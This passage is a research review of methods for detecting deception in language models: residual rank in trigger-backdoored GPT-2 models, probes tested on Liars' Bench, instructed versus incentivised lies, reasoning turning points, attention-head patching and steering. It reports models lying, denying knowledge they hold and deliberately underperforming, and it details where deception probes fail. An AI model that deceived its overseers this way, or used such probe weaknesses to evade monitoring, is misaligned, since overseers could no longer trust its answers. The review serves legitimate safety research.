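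Nyoma compared them by a measure called residual rank. The activations for a prompt form a table with one row per token, and its singular values show how much of the table's content lies along each of its main patterns, from largest to smallest. Then

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all of them).

A high value means that eight patterns are not enough to describe the activations. The value was 0.165 for the deceptive model and 0.077 for the naive liar in GPT-2 small, and 0.178 and 0.078 respectively in GPT-2 medium. Nyoma interprets the gap as a conflict between the answer the model gives and the one it represents internally.

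The trigger could explain the gap even if there is no conflict, because it makes the prompt longer and a longer prompt has more singular values. A 12-token question has four singular values beyond the top eight, and three more tokens would give it seven. The honest answers, which also came without the trigger, had almost the same residual rank as the naive liar's (0.076 and 0.082). An easy check would be to put a meaningless word before the naive liar's questions.

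Nyoma did control for length in a different experiment, where Qwen2.5-1.5B gave false answers as part of a story. Padding the honest prompts with a repeated word lowered the ratio of lie scores to honest scores from 1.49 to 1.33, but all 20 lies still scored higher. But repeated words add nearly identical rows, so they may raise residual rank less than ordinary text of the same length. In a bluffing game, two other models invented their own false answers, and again every lie scored higher than the true answer to the same question. None of these later tests included a naive liar.

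Another way to hold the words constant is to use a sentence that is sometimes a lie and sometimes honest. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when not pressured to lie. In one of its seven datasets, models are asked hazardous questions and deny knowing answers that they have been shown to know. For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies are exactly "I do not know the answer."

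Al Zami and colleagues first tried directions from a contrast between deceptive and honest role-play. On identical sentences, the three main versions of these directions did no better than random directions in the Llama and Qwen models. On the full dataset, the directions had mostly tracked the wording of a denial.

They then built a direction from 60 questions with well-known answers and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. It probably reflects whether the model knows the answer, since the model had not chosen to lie in any of the scripted examples. It may also reflect the topic, because a text classifier distinguished the two sets of questions 95% of the time. An observer who reads the denial and can detect that the model knows the answer can identify the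 lie, even if the model has no component for deceiving.

### Deception with a motive

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that a model was instructed to tell with lies it told because it had an incentive. Llama-3.1-70B received a scenario, a fact and a question about the fact. Some prompts instructed it to be honest or deceptive, while others only made deception useful. Another language model judged whether each uninstructed answer was honest, invented something or left something out.

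Probes trained on the uninstructed cases identified instructed deception with 98% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed cases reached at most 89% on the uninstructed ones, close to the 93% reached by probes trained on uninstructed cases. But probes trained on instructed examples to name the type of deception recognized only 16% of the uninstructed inventions and 39% of the omissions, although they labelled nearly all the honest answers correctly.

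Probe accuracy also depended on which token was measured. At the last token of an uninstructed prompt, probes predicted whether the model would deceive with only 53% accuracy. They could read this information only during the response.

Merrill and Srivastava located turning points by how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning raised the rate of deception. For sentence *k*, the rise is

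Δ_k = P(deceptive ending, given sentences 1 to k) − P(deceptive ending, given sentences 1 to k − 1).

If 10 of 50 sampled continuations end in deception without the sentence and 30 of 50 with it, Δ_k is 0.4, which passes the team's threshold of 0.3. The standard error of this difference is at most 0.1, so the threshold is about three standard errors. Testing every sentence would take too much compute, so they keep halving the interval where the deception rate rises most and test about 14 or 15 points in each response. If the true rate never changed, jumps this large would occur by chance in only 1% or 2% of responses, so chance explains few of the turning points they found.

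People could see the change as well. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the reasoning they were shown stopped just before the turning point, and in 79% when it included one more sentence. The wording varied from one situation to another, and a classifier based on vocabulary could not predict turning points in situations it had not been trained on (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.54). Classifiers using summaries of attention patterns did better (0.64 to 0.73) but were still far from reliable.

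To find heads that matter at these points, the team estimated how much the probability of the deceptive sentence would fall if each head's activation were replaced with one from an honest alternative. They kept the smallest set of heads that at least halved this probability in the card game. This set had 8 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 32 and 64 in two Qwen models, and 128 in gpt-oss-20b.

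Patching these heads also made deceptive sentences less likely in the other four situations, but the controls support this result more strongly for the first three models than for gpt-oss-20b. In every model, activations from honest sentences lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence more than activations from unrelated deceptive sentences did. In gpt-oss-20b, patching random heads also lowered it by about 27%, and pushing the selected heads in a *deceptive* direction, taken from other examples, lowered it by 51%. If these heads simply promoted deception, that push should have raised the probability. It probably disrupted the exact wording, which would also explain some of the 77% drop from honest activations.

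### Where probes fail

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. The probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on models concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in tests.

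Natarajan and colleagues tried the same recipe on Gemma-2-9B with ten datasets, and its average AUC was only 0.69. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.52, close to guessing. The table shows some of the largest gaps between contrasts, along with one success:

| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Pretending to be honest or deceptive | A game of convincing someone of a falsehood | 0.98 |
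| Natarajan and colleagues | Pretending to be honest or deceptive | Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.37 |
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | About 0.55 |
| Ying and colleagues | Statements by a supposedly dishonest speaker | Ordinary true and false statements | About 0.28 |
| Al Zami and colleagues, on Liars' Bench | Instructions to be honest or deceptive | Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 |

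An AUC of 0.12 means the probe separated honest from deceptive answers well but ranked them backwards, since reversing the scores would give 0.88. The probe had learned something that goes with deception in one setting and with honesty in another. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model truthfully answered a question about a known software fault, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. This suggests that the probe may have been responding to the model's departure from its assigned role.

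The team trained 2,000 probes to find out which training choices affect performance. The pair of prompts used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7%, and the set of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that probes detect an intention to deceive, since changing the content hardly affects performance. But the experiment can't rule out that the probes respond to the wording of the prompt, which would produce the same pattern.

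The choice of layer may matter more than this small effect suggests, because the comparison covered only three layers. On Liars' Bench, the probe that scored 0.12 read layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, while a similar probe at the middle layer ranked the same lies well. But the middle-layer probe caught none of those lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers.

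Choosing prompts to match the kind of deception helps somewhat. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. With the best pair for each dataset, the average AUC rose to 0.80, but they used the test results to choose those pairs. A single pair chosen in advance reached 0.72. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only eight of the 16 kinds.

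Ying and colleagues got much better results by training one probe on everything at once. It did well on all their datasets, including the two kinds of lie on which the other probes failed. So the failures in the table don't prove that the model lacks a shared signal, because a narrow contrast may not find it. They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes' directions predicted only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a cosine weighted by how much the activations vary in each direction predicted 98%. Luikham took ordinary cosines of about 0.5 between instructed and uninstructed deception as evidence of a shared component. Given Ying and colleagues' result, the success of Luikham's probes across settings is better evidence for that component than the cosines are.

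### Deceiving, acting or following orders?

Some of these failures may come from unreliable labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

They distinguish a trained reflex from an action chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it presumably doesn't reason about what they think. A model that has learned to answer wrongly after a trigger may be more like the opossum. The distinction applies directly to the GPT-2 models in *Rift*, which had learned a response to one word that brought them no benefit.

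Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues used a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified materials and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and expression as if it were writing a novel. The benchmark would count the denial as dishonest, although the model may have taken the exchange as fiction. When the researchers told the model to stop role-playing, it nearly always did.

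A prompt can also change what a model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They reason that this answer may not be a lie. The same doubt applies to the row about agreeing with users in the table above. There, the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. If the user had persuaded the model, the new answer would not be a lie, and a lie detector should not flag it.

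A model's written reasoning can help label deception, because the model sometimes states its plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but warn that they would miss deception the model doesn't state. A probe trained on these labels might also detect only the wording of a stated plan. Merrill and Srivastava label outcomes instead of stated plans, but this counts some honest errors as deception.

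### Units, directions or attention heads?

A probe shows where information about deception can be read. To find out whether a model uses it there, researchers have steered models by adding the directions to activations or subtracting them:

| Study | Model | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Luikham | Llama-3.1-70B | Subtracting directions made 86% to 97% of inventing responses honest, against 35% for random directions |
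| Nyoma | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Adding the direction produced a plausible lie in 0 of 8 cases; subtracting it restored the truth in 0 of 8 |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Specialized directions slightly favoured correct answers, and the general one slightly favoured wrong answers |
| Zolfaghari | Five models | Small, inconsistent changes, often with garbled text |

Only Luikham obtained a large effect, and the directions that worked best came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect uninstructed deception. How well probes detected deception at a position was therefore a poor guide to how well directions from that position could change it. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were few inventing responses and even random directions made a third of them honest. By contrast, the direction in *Rift* separated lies from honest answers very well but had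 no useful effect on either.

Attention heads look more promising than probe directions because Merrill and Srivastava selected the heads for their effect on the model's output. Their result also suggests how a localizer could miss a compact mechanism, since eight heads could leave only a faint difference spread over all 4,096 units of a layer. However, these heads may help a model settle on any decision, honest or not.

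The evidence for individual units is the most limited. Long and colleagues come closest with their sparse features, but each feature is a direction through many coordinates. None of these studies ranks single coordinates by a deception contrast and then ablates the top ones.

The pairs of honest and deceptive sentences at turning points would suit that experiment. A researcher could rank the coordinates in the card game, then replace the top 1% with their values from the honest sentence in the other four situations and count how many of 50 continuations still end in deception. Patching the eight heads, or a single direction, in the same responses would show which change prevents the most deception with the least damage to everything else. The weights of existing probes could give an early hint about whether ranking units will work. If a few dozen coordinates account for most of a probe's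 squared weight (after scaling each coordinate by how much it varies), a unit localizer has a reasonable chance of finding them. If it takes thousands, ranking single units is probably the wrong approach.
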